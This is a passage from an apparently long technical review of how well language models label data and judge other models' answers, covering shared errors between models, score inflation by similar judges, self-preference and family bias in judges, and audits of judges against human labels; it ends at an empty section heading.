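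That choice affects a small model's measured accuracy. In the moderation example, the small model agrees with the human moderators on 80% of posts and with the large model on 86%, so a developer who treated the large model's labels as correct would overstate the small model's accuracy by six points. If the two models' errors were independent, they would agree on 74% of posts, and the developer would understate the small model's accuracy by six points.

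### Large models as the reference

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, which tests whether cheap models can do coding that social scientists usually give to people. It has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers, in five categories: genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral questions and descriptions of standard procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half. They and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled the posts, and a post entered the set only if all three models gave it the same label.

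The core half of the set has 100 posts in each category. The other half, "hard sarcasm", contains only sarcastic critiques that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had mislabelled. In September 2025, Haman ran 59 cheap models on both halves. The best of them agreed with the three large models on 97% to 99.8% of all posts, but many of the smallest models failed almost completely on hard sarcasm.

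| Model | Match on core posts | Match on hard sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.4% | 4.2% |

Sarcasm accounts for most of the difference between small and large models here. On core posts, the 59 models matched an average of 52% of the labels for sarcastic critique and 93% to 96% for each of the other categories. A model that never recognised sarcasm but labelled everything else correctly would score 80% on the core, a little more than Llama 3.2 3B did. Size is not the only influence, since three versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, all with about 7 billion parameters, matched 12%, 46% and 70% of the hard sarcasm labels.

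The way Haman built the set makes high scores easier to reach. Two of the three large models wrote the posts, each post was meant to be a "perfect example" of one category, and the core kept only posts whose label matched the category they were written for. The three models agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the core, but this is weaker evidence that the categories are clear than the same agreement would be on posts from real people, which often fit two categories or none.

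On real texts, dropping the items that models disagree on can make their labels look more reliable. In *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) had people and models label 470 peer-review comments as checking a paper's claims or methods, judging the value of its contribution, or neither. The majority label of three open models matched the majority label of five people on 90% of comments. The three models were unanimous on about 85% of comments. The match was 95.8% on those comments and 56.5% on the rest. Discarding the comments the models disagreed on would therefore have raised the match by almost six points without improving any of the models.

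Haman chose the hard sarcasm posts because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on them, so scores on them don't measure how far newer models have improved on it, and any model with the same weakness will also do badly. The 4% for Llama 3.2 3B is therefore not its success rate on sarcasm in general. The hard half also contains only one category, so a model that labelled every post as sarcastic critique would match every label in it and 60% of those in the full set, more than GPT-4o mini's 55%.

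The only human check was Haman's review of all 1,000 posts together with their labels, to catch obvious mismatches. A reviewer who sees the label first may accept a reading they would not have reached alone. One post warmly praises a trial in which mindfulness raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models called it sarcastic, and the rest took it as genuine praise. The "sarcastic" label is probably right, since a model generated the post to be sarcastic, but no independent readers have labelled the posts, so it is unknown whether people would notice the sarcasm.

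Some of the high scores could also come from similarities between models in the same family, since the top four cheap models are all Gemini models and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to write and label the posts. This can't explain much, because GLM 4 32B and Llama 4 Maverick, whose developers had no model among the three, both scored above 98%. A bigger concern is that the results may not carry over to real posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which used social media posts about US elections, the majority vote of several models matched that of crowd workers well on clearly defined categories but less well on satire.

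### Choosing which sentences matter

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people on a task that has no right answer. Users of a highlighting service had marked passages in 120 web documents for their own purposes, producing 2,523 sets of marks. The researchers asked 18 models to rank every sentence in each document by importance and kept the top fifth of each ranking. To compare sets of equal size, they used only readers who had marked at least a fifth of a document's sentences, and randomly cut larger sets to that size.

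Much of the raw overlap between two sets comes from where the sentences are. If two readers both tend to mark long sentences near the start, they will share many of them without having similar views about the content. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly swapped each chosen sentence for a random one of similar position and length, and counted how many sentences two such random sets shared. Then

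excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences shared by the random sets) / sentences in each set.

In the median document, which has 70 sentences, each reader or model chooses 14.

| Pair | Shared | Expected from position and length | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 4.1 | 3.5 | +0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | +0.203 |

The correction seems to work, because pairs of older summarising algorithms, which should have little in common beyond position and length, score close to zero.

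The two models in the table are an unusually similar pair. The median was +0.093 across all 153 pairs of models, +0.041 for pairs of small models (about the same as for pairs of readers) and +0.164 for pairs of frontier models. Pairs that differed in size class, developer, country and whether their weights were public had a median of +0.105, so models of different sizes can agree considerably more than two small ones do. The frontier models were also mostly newer, so the study can't separate the effects of size and release date.

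Small models agree less with one another at least partly because some of them do the task badly, so their low figure doesn't mean that they choose as people do. Llama 3.1 8B returned the sentences in their original order on 22% of documents, and three other models did so on 12% to 16%. Granite 4.1 8B had almost no excess agreement with readers, at +0.006.

No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at +0.047, but its confidence interval included the +0.040 agreement between readers. There was little room for a higher score, since even the combined choices of six readers predicted another reader's marks at only +0.056. This limit does not apply to agreement between models, which for the newest models was more than four times the agreement between readers.

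The size of this gap depends on how the sets are selected. A model's set contains its strongest choices, while a reader's is a random sample of the sentences they marked. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe also cut the sets of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 at random, agreement between the two models fell from +0.203 to +0.122, which halved the difference between their agreement and that of two readers. Among readers who had marked at least two and a half times as many sentences as the comparison used, both kinds of agreement fell to zero.

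The models also shared an instruction to rank by importance, while the readers had no instruction. In one test, the researchers instead told a model to predict what a reader would mark. Its agreement with its original choices was 39% of its usual agreement with itself, compared with 91% when they only reworded the original instruction. The new instruction may also have made the model worse at choosing, but the models' shared goal probably explains at least part of their agreement.

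### Coding with the same rules

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of mathematics tutoring in which people and models had the same codebook, a set of written rules for explaining a student's wrong answer from the conversation with the tutor. The codebook has five explanations: the student was unsure, used numbers from another problem, chose the wrong operation, had a conceptual gap, or slipped while using a correct method. A sixth label, "not applicable", is for conversations with too little information.

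Two researchers labelled 100 conversations separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.59. They then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the settled human labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning (0.59) and a majority vote of the three main models (0.57) agreed with the human labels no better.

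Random noise can't explain why the models agreed on so many labels that the people rejected. For every other category, the models' most common mistake was to choose "conceptual gap". When labeling procedural slips, they chose it 61% of the time, although there were only six such conversations. They used "not applicable" on 9% to 10% of conversations, while the people used it on 21%. In one case, the recording cut off halfway through a student's calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

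Na and Kim found a similar pattern with two groups of models. One group was the three open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The two groups' majority labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, and with the majority of the five people at 0.63 and 0.69. Each group marked 75 comments as judging a paper's value, while the people marked 51. Given the kappa of 0.84, at least 60 of the comments must have been the same for both groups, but the people marked only 42 of the open models' 75. The two groups therefore shared roughly 20 apparent errors. A developer who checked the open models against the frontier ones would have missed these.

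Models do not always agree this well. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026), seven models looked for features of rituals, such as synchronised dancing, in anthropologists' descriptions. The average kappa between two models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between two human coders. Llama 3.2 3B lowered the average because it reported a feature in nearly every text, including over 98% of the texts that lacked it. But the other pairs would average only about 0.32 even if every pair that included this model scored zero. How well models agree therefore depends on the task and on which models a study includes.

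### Shared bias or more consistent coding

When models agree with one another more than with people, the models may share a bias, or they may apply the rules with fewer random errors than people do. The second explanation can be tested by measuring how well models and people agree.

Suppose that people and models are all trying to give the same labels and differ only in how often they slip at random. With two equally common labels, the kappa between two such coders is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are their accuracies. It follows that

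kappa between a model and a person = √(kappa between two models × kappa between two people).

If the models differ from people only in making fewer slips, they should therefore agree with people more than people agree with each other. The highlighting score behaves roughly the same way, so the prediction can apply to that study too. In the table, "two models" means two groups of models for the peer-review comments, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 for the highlights.

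| Task | Two people | Two models | Predicted, model and person | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversations | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Peer-review comments | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Highlighted sentences | 0.036 | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.032 (GPT-5.4) |

Agreement between models and people is lower than predicted in every case, so fewer slips can't be the whole explanation. The calculation is approximate because the coding tasks have more than two labels and the labels are not equally common. The tutoring sample is also small enough that 0.67 lies within the confidence intervals of two of the three models. But the tutoring models were compared with settled labels, which should be more reliable than one person's and so easier to match.

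The shortfall means that the models and the people tended toward different labels on some items. It does not show which group was right, because people can share habits too, and trained coders often follow unwritten conventions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for statements about European Council summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model given only the written rules will disagree with the trained coders for the same reason.

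Tai and Li therefore recommend reading a sample of the disagreements and asking whether the codebook's rules clearly support the model's label, clearly support the human label or leave the matter open. The model has made an error that better prompting or training might fix only if the rules support the human label. If they support the model's label, the human label needs review, and if they leave the matter open, the codebook needs review.

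Clearer rules can increase agreement between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their 14 studies, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at 0.54 to 0.64. However, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the new rules than the old ones. More detailed rules may therefore increase a large model's agreement with people but reduce its agreement with a small model.

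The order of categories in the tutoring codebook could explain some of the lean towards "conceptual gap". Coders take the first category that fits, and "conceptual gap" comes before "procedural slip" and "not applicable", so a model that followed the order strictly might stop there too soon. But the other three categories come before "conceptual gap", and the models most often mistook those for conceptual gaps too. A shared bias better explains these errors. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) reports another shared lean, in which three models all overused the category "Sharing Negative Feedback", by up to five times.

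Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained human coders and five models apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI assistant. For each message, they measured agreement between two coders, human or model, as the number of codes both applied divided by the number at least one applied. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 between models, but averaged only 0.30 between a model and a person. The models were about as consistent with one another as the people were, so the lower agreement between the two groups suggests that models and people understood the codes differently. An expert who doesn't know which labels came from people can help to decide who is right.

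The expert preferred the human codes in 51.5% of the 515 comparisons that had a clear winner, and the models' codes in 48.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human coders in 59% of its comparisons, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, beat them in 37%. The result also depended on the code. When only one side had used a code for English language skills, the expert supported the models in 61% of cases and the people in 30%. For a code about adapting help to students of different levels, the expert supported the models in 27% and the people in 86%. The models seem to have corrected a habit the human coders shared on some codes and shown a bias of their own on others.

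A different expert might have chosen a different label. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychologists reviewed 101 texts on which GPT-4's labels differed from the human ones. Each psychologist chose GPT-4's label about as often as the human one, but they agreed poorly with one another, and one rejected both labels in 45% of cases.

Testing whether a model can replace one person can miss biases that models share. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a model and checked whether the group's alpha stayed about the same. It did for a set of film ratings, but the test could not establish this for a set from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each group contained only one model, so a bias common to several models would not show up as extra agreement, as it would if a developer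 replaced the whole group with models.

Agreement among several large models is still useful evidence about a label. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human coders had also assigned a code 12% of the time when only one of the five models chose it, and 63% of the time when all five did. But in more than a third of the unanimous cases, the human coders had not assigned the code. A developer who wants to score a small model against labels that large models agree on should therefore have people label a sample of those items without seeing the models' answers.

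## How shared errors change a judge's scores

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer, which may be wrong on the same items as the model it grades. The simplest such judge answers every question itself and marks another model's answer right when the two match. Few real judges work this way, but the scores from one that does can be calculated exactly, and the calculation predicts much of what researchers have found in real judges.

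### A judge that marks by its own answers

Suppose two models answer the same multiple-choice questions with accuracies of 90% and 80% and, like the two moderation models, are both wrong on 8% of them. Each question now has several wrong options, so two wrong answers can differ. Suppose the models pick the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the average that Kim and colleagues found on the HELM leaderboard. They then give the same wrong answer on 0.6 × 8% = 4.8% of all questions.

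| Outcome | Share of questions | Do the answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 78.0% | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 4.8% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3.2% | No |
| Only the stronger model right | 12.0% | No |
| Only the weaker model right | 2.0% | No |

If the stronger model is the judge, it gives the weaker one a score of 78% + 4.8% = 82.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. It wrongly passes the 4.8% of answers that repeat its own mistakes, and wrongly fails the 2% that only the weaker model gets right. In general,

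inflation = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share on which the graded model is right and the judge is wrong.

If the weaker model is the judge, the first term is still 4.8%, but the second is now 12%. The stronger model's score is therefore 7.2 points too low, which again makes it 82.8%. Two such models always give each other the same score, because the score is how often they agree, whichever one is the judge, so the scores can't be used to tell which model is better.

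The stronger judge overrates the weaker model only because they share so many mistakes. If their errors were independent and each question had four options, they would give the same wrong answer to 0.7% of questions, and on 8% the weaker model would be right and the judge wrong. The judge would then give the weaker model a score of 72.7%, which is 7.3 points below its true accuracy.

A judge can also overrate a model slightly stronger than itself if the two are similar enough. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy grades a similar model with 82% accuracy. Both are wrong on 17% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, so the judge accepts wrong answers on 10.2% of all questions. It rejects correct answers on the 3% where only the model is right, which leaves the model's score 7.2 points too high. But this judge would give a perfect model a score of only 80%, and it must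 underrate any model with accuracy above 90%. A model that accurate is right on more than 10% of all questions where the judge is wrong, and is itself wrong on less than 10%, so the judge rejects more correct answers than it can accept wrong ones.

A judge can therefore rank a weaker model above a stronger one if the weaker model shares more of the judge's errors. The judge with 90% accuracy gives the weaker model in the table a score of 82.8%. It would give only 77.0% to a model with 85% accuracy whose errors were independent of the judge's.

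The link to CAPA, which measures similarity after allowing for accuracy, is also exact. Using only the models' chosen answers,

score = Ce + CAPA × (1 − Ce),

where Ce is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example, Ce is 0.727 and CAPA is 0.37. With the accuracies fixed, every extra 0.1 of CAPA adds 2.7 points to the score.

### Leaderboard answers

Kim and colleagues applied this marking rule to real answers from the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. They chose the most accurate model from each company on HELM and of each architecture on Hugging Face as judges. They then rescored the other models using each judge's answers as the answer key, and compared these scores with the models' true accuracies.

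On both leaderboards, judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. They often overrated models from their own company or with their own architecture the most. The rule itself causes some of the underrating, because a judge whose errors were independent of other models' errors would underrate every model that did better than guessing. The overrating is therefore evidence of shared mistakes, although faults in the answer key will account for some of it.

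The effect can be very large for near-identical models. If Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, the pair with almost identical errors on HELM, had graded each other by this rule, each would have overrated the other by roughly 20 points.

Every judge in this test was the best model of its company or architecture, so the related models it graded were all weaker. A developer who uses a vendor's largest model to grade its smaller ones is in the same position and will probably overrate them. Having the small model grade the large one would not help, because the score would be exactly the same.

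### Free-text answers

In practice, most judges read an answer and decide whether it is right, so the answer can change which answer the judge treats as correct. Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity still matters in this setting. They gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options, once as multiple choice and once as free response. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

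Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 41% correctly and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. The judge therefore overrated Qwen2.5-7B by 30 points and Llama 3.1 70B by 16, which reversed their order.

This example probably overstates the favouritism. In a separate check, five judges with access to the correct answers voted on the free-text responses. Most models did 5 to 10 points worse on free text than on multiple choice, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well. Some of Qwen2.5-7B's lead may therefore be due to better answers.

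Across all the models, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it graded averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation comes from accuracy, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely scores and similarity are related after controlling for accuracy.

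| Judge | Partial correlation of score with similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 |

All nine figures are positive and statistically significant, and Goel and colleagues call the effect affinity bias. It is stronger in the five judges below 32 billion parameters than in the four larger ones. With fewer than 40 models per judge, the individual figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Llama 3.3 70B runs from 0.03 to 0.60), but a regression on accuracy and similarity together gave the same pattern. The smaller judges' scores depended less on whether a model's answers were right, and more on how much the model resembled the judge, than the larger judges' scores did. The coefficient for accuracy was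 0.43 to 0.69 in the smaller judges and 0.86 to 1.04 in the larger ones, and the coefficient for similarity was 0.59 to 1.15 and 0.41 to 0.61 respectively.

These correlations control for multiple-choice accuracy but not for the quality of free-text answers. Qwen and Gemma models write unusually good free-text answers, which could explain part of the effect in Qwen and Gemma judges. This is a less likely explanation for the same effect in Llama and Ministral judges.

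Affinity was only one reason the scores were too high. Compared with the five judges that had the correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B passed too many wrong answers from every kind of model, including weak ones it had little in common with. Qwen2.5-72B was good at rejecting weak models' mistakes but passed too many from strong models. Goel and colleagues attribute this to strong models being more like the judge. Another possible reason is that strong models' wrong answers are more convincing to any judge.

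### Reference answers, rubrics and easy checks

For any judge, inflation is the share of answers that are wrong but pass, minus the share that are right but fail. The earlier formula is a special case that applies only when the judge must rely on its own answer to reach a verdict.

Giving the judge a reference answer is the most direct way to reduce score inflation from shared errors. It can remove nearly all of the inflation but still leave scores much too low. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with reference answers wrongly passed only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. As a result, the overall score was 9.8 points too low. Incomplete references lower the scores of models that give correct answers missing from the reference list, whether or not those models resemble the judge.

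References help less when a task has many acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on finding errors in news summaries. The judge scored 0.552 when given a human-written reference summary instead of the article, and 0.565 when given neither. The reference led it to reject correct sentences.

Judges also don't always follow the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that many judges disregarded the wrong answers when they conflicted with the judge's own knowledge. Changing the prompt didn't fix this. The judge's knowledge was often right in that experiment, but if a judge also disregards correct references when its knowledge is wrong, it will still accept errors that it shares with the graded model.

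Pombal and colleagues found in 2026 that judges favoured their own outputs even when the rubric was a list of objective yes-or-no criteria. A rubric should leave less room for the judge's overall impression, because it splits the verdict into separate criteria.

Some answers are easier to check than to produce. A judge that can't solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. On such tasks, a judge may not accept the wrong answers it would have given itself, though Goel and colleagues point out that a shared preference for a certain style could still affect the score.

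Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers to them. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, using questions with a known right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy in answering and its accuracy in judging was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming.

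### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge that used its own answers as the answer key would give itself 100%. Real judges are also biased towards their own answers, but a good model's answers are often better than the alternatives, so researchers have to work out how much of a high self-score is due to bias.

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly legitimate. They looked at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a mathematics problem in such a pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

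That figure is a poor measure of how well the model judges, because a model much stronger than its rivals will have written the right answer in most of these pairs. If it wrote the right answer in 96 pairs out of 100 and always voted for itself, it would be correct 96% of the time without reading anything.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs in which its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in general knowledge. This rate tended to be higher for stronger models, which made fewer mistakes but were worse at recognising them.

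Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it. As a control, they took each question the judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and asked the judge to compare that with the same rival answer as before. If the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer just as often, its vote doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

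Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The remainder was spread unevenly, as the results for Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU show.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
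| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The 3B judge votes for a wrong answer about half the time regardless of who wrote it, which looks like guessing. The larger judges favour their own mistakes. This tendency also grows with model size among Llama and Gemma judges on MMLU, although each figure for the largest models is based on only 50 to 123 questions.

This is compatible with the finding that similarity affects small judges more, because the two studies measured different things. Goel and colleagues measured how much scores depend on any similarity to the judge, whereas the control used by Roytburg and colleagues removes any preference that extends to other models' mistakes. A judge that passes its own errors and a similar model's errors equally often would show no self-preference in the Roytburg test but would still inflate both models' scores. Leaving the judge's own model out of a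 ranking would therefore still leave the similar model's score inflated.

Asking the judge to reason before it gives a verdict may help. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained to reason at length picked them least often. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results once they applied their control, and Qwen judges favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

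### Self-preference in current models

Those experiments mostly used models from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, one more capable and one mid-range from each of four developers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

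To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. The average ranks below are calculated from the differences and win rates they report.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
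| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The more capable model had the larger difference in three of the four families, with Gemini the exception. The differences are not fully comparable, though. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could not have ranked itself much more than one place higher.

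The result also depends on whether researchers measure raw scores or rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Raw scores can hide favouritism because they also reflect how strict a judge is in general.

Judges seem to favor their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Removing the five grading criteria also made little difference, with an average of 1.26 places. The most likely explanation is that the same preferences, for example in style, format or choice of evidence, shape both how a model writes and how it judges.

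In simulated patient consultations, the difference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. The study shows that judges disagree with others about their own work, but it does not show whether the judges are wrong, because doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers.

### Preference for related models

On average, judges from the same family as a model ranked its answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it can't show whether judges favour other models in their family as well as themselves.

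*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of model family by never letting a judge grade its own output. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers to 194 open-ended prompts, producing 9,312 verdicts.

Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families gives the wrong result as a measure of favouritism. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 points and the Yi judge did not favour its family at all. But the measure mostly tracked answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95, and Qwen's answers were the best while Yi's were the weakest.

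Comparing how much different judges support the same family's answers removes the effect of answer quality. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% support and the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a family preference of 7.6 points. The preference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. On a subset with human verdicts, controlling for which answer people chose did not reduce the family preference, but this check is limited because the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of items.

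Most open-ended prompts have no right answer, so shared factual mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason judges prefer text from their own model family. Familiar wording is a more likely cause. On average, a judge gave each token of text from a model in its own family about twice the probability it gave tokens from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since models in the same family may share other traits that correlate with familiar wording.

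The 6.7-point average is probably too low. Judges picked different winners in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which hides any preference in them.

*Play Favorites* (2025), which also controlled for quality, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even underrated its own answers. Llama also had the smallest preference in the later study, so the difference between families may be real. Even a small preference matters when models perform similarly. In *Play Favorites*, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size as the judges' bias towards themselves.

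### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some developers train a small model specifically to judge because it costs less to run than a large general one. Its training examples come from models that exist at the time, but it will later have to grade newer and stronger models.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to pick the right answer from two attempts at a mathematics problem. Both attempts in a pair came from the same model, so a judge's preference for one model family could not determine its choice. They trained the judges on attempts by four models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested them on attempts by five generally newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

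Every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the judge and the training method. The largest judge had both the smallest and the largest drop, depending on how it was trained, so larger judges were not reliably less affected. Some of the drop may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, however the judge was trained.

Retraining the judges while keeping the test the same separates these explanations. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate at judging such answers than judges trained on answers from the older, weaker models. The gain was at most 2 points for judges that learned only by imitating good verdicts, and at least 4 points for those whose training also contrasted good verdicts with bad ones. The retrained judges remained usable on the older models' answers, with accuracy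 changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

A developer can update an existing judge for each new generation of models instead of training a new one. When Singh and colleagues trained the existing judges further on the stronger models' answers, the drop shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for Llama, from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral and from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral.

These figures measure how often a judge picks the right answer from a pair, not whether it would score a new model too high or too low. New questions often lowered accuracy more than new models did. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, and the largest judge lost up to 10 points.

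## Audits of judges against human labels

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels or with answers known to be correct. The broadest such audit is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 human-preference comparisons from MT-Bench and 350 fact-based ones from JudgeBench. They also used RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with the better answer in each labeled.

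### Siblings on three benchmarks

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the reference labels. Each row pairs two models that one vendor released within about two months of each other, with the more expensive model first.

| Judges | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.88, 0.78 | 0.88, 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.61, 0.37 | 0.88, 0.80 |
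| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.83, 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45, 0.43 | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.62 |

The more expensive model has the higher kappa in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but many of the gaps are tiny. GPT-4.1's lead on JudgeBench is about five items out of 350. GPT-5.4's lead there is clearly too large to be chance, since it was right on 81% of items and its mini version on 70%.

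A judge model's vendor can matter more than its tier. On JudgeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens, had a kappa of 0.65, while GPT-5.4, which costs $2.50, had 0.61. Both ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for GPT-5.4 as people normally use it.

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. A judge must work out which answer is right to do well on JudgeBench, and newer models are much better at this. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it stayed at 0.45 to 0.46 for all three. A developer who picked a judge by its MT-Bench result could easily end up with one that is poor at spotting factual errors.

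Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example, ranking 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from 17th to 5th. The ranks exaggerate these changes, because the kappas of the judges in 5th to 17th place on MT-Bench are all within 0.035 of each other. Llama's kappa was only 0.02 below Claude Opus 4.6's on MT-Bench but 0.59 below it on JudgeBench.

Reasoning settings may explain some of the changes in rank. Norman and colleagues turned off or severely limited reasoning in most of the models that support it, but they list no such limit for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. Both models rose at least six places on JudgeBench, where reasoning should help most.

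### How ties affect the figures

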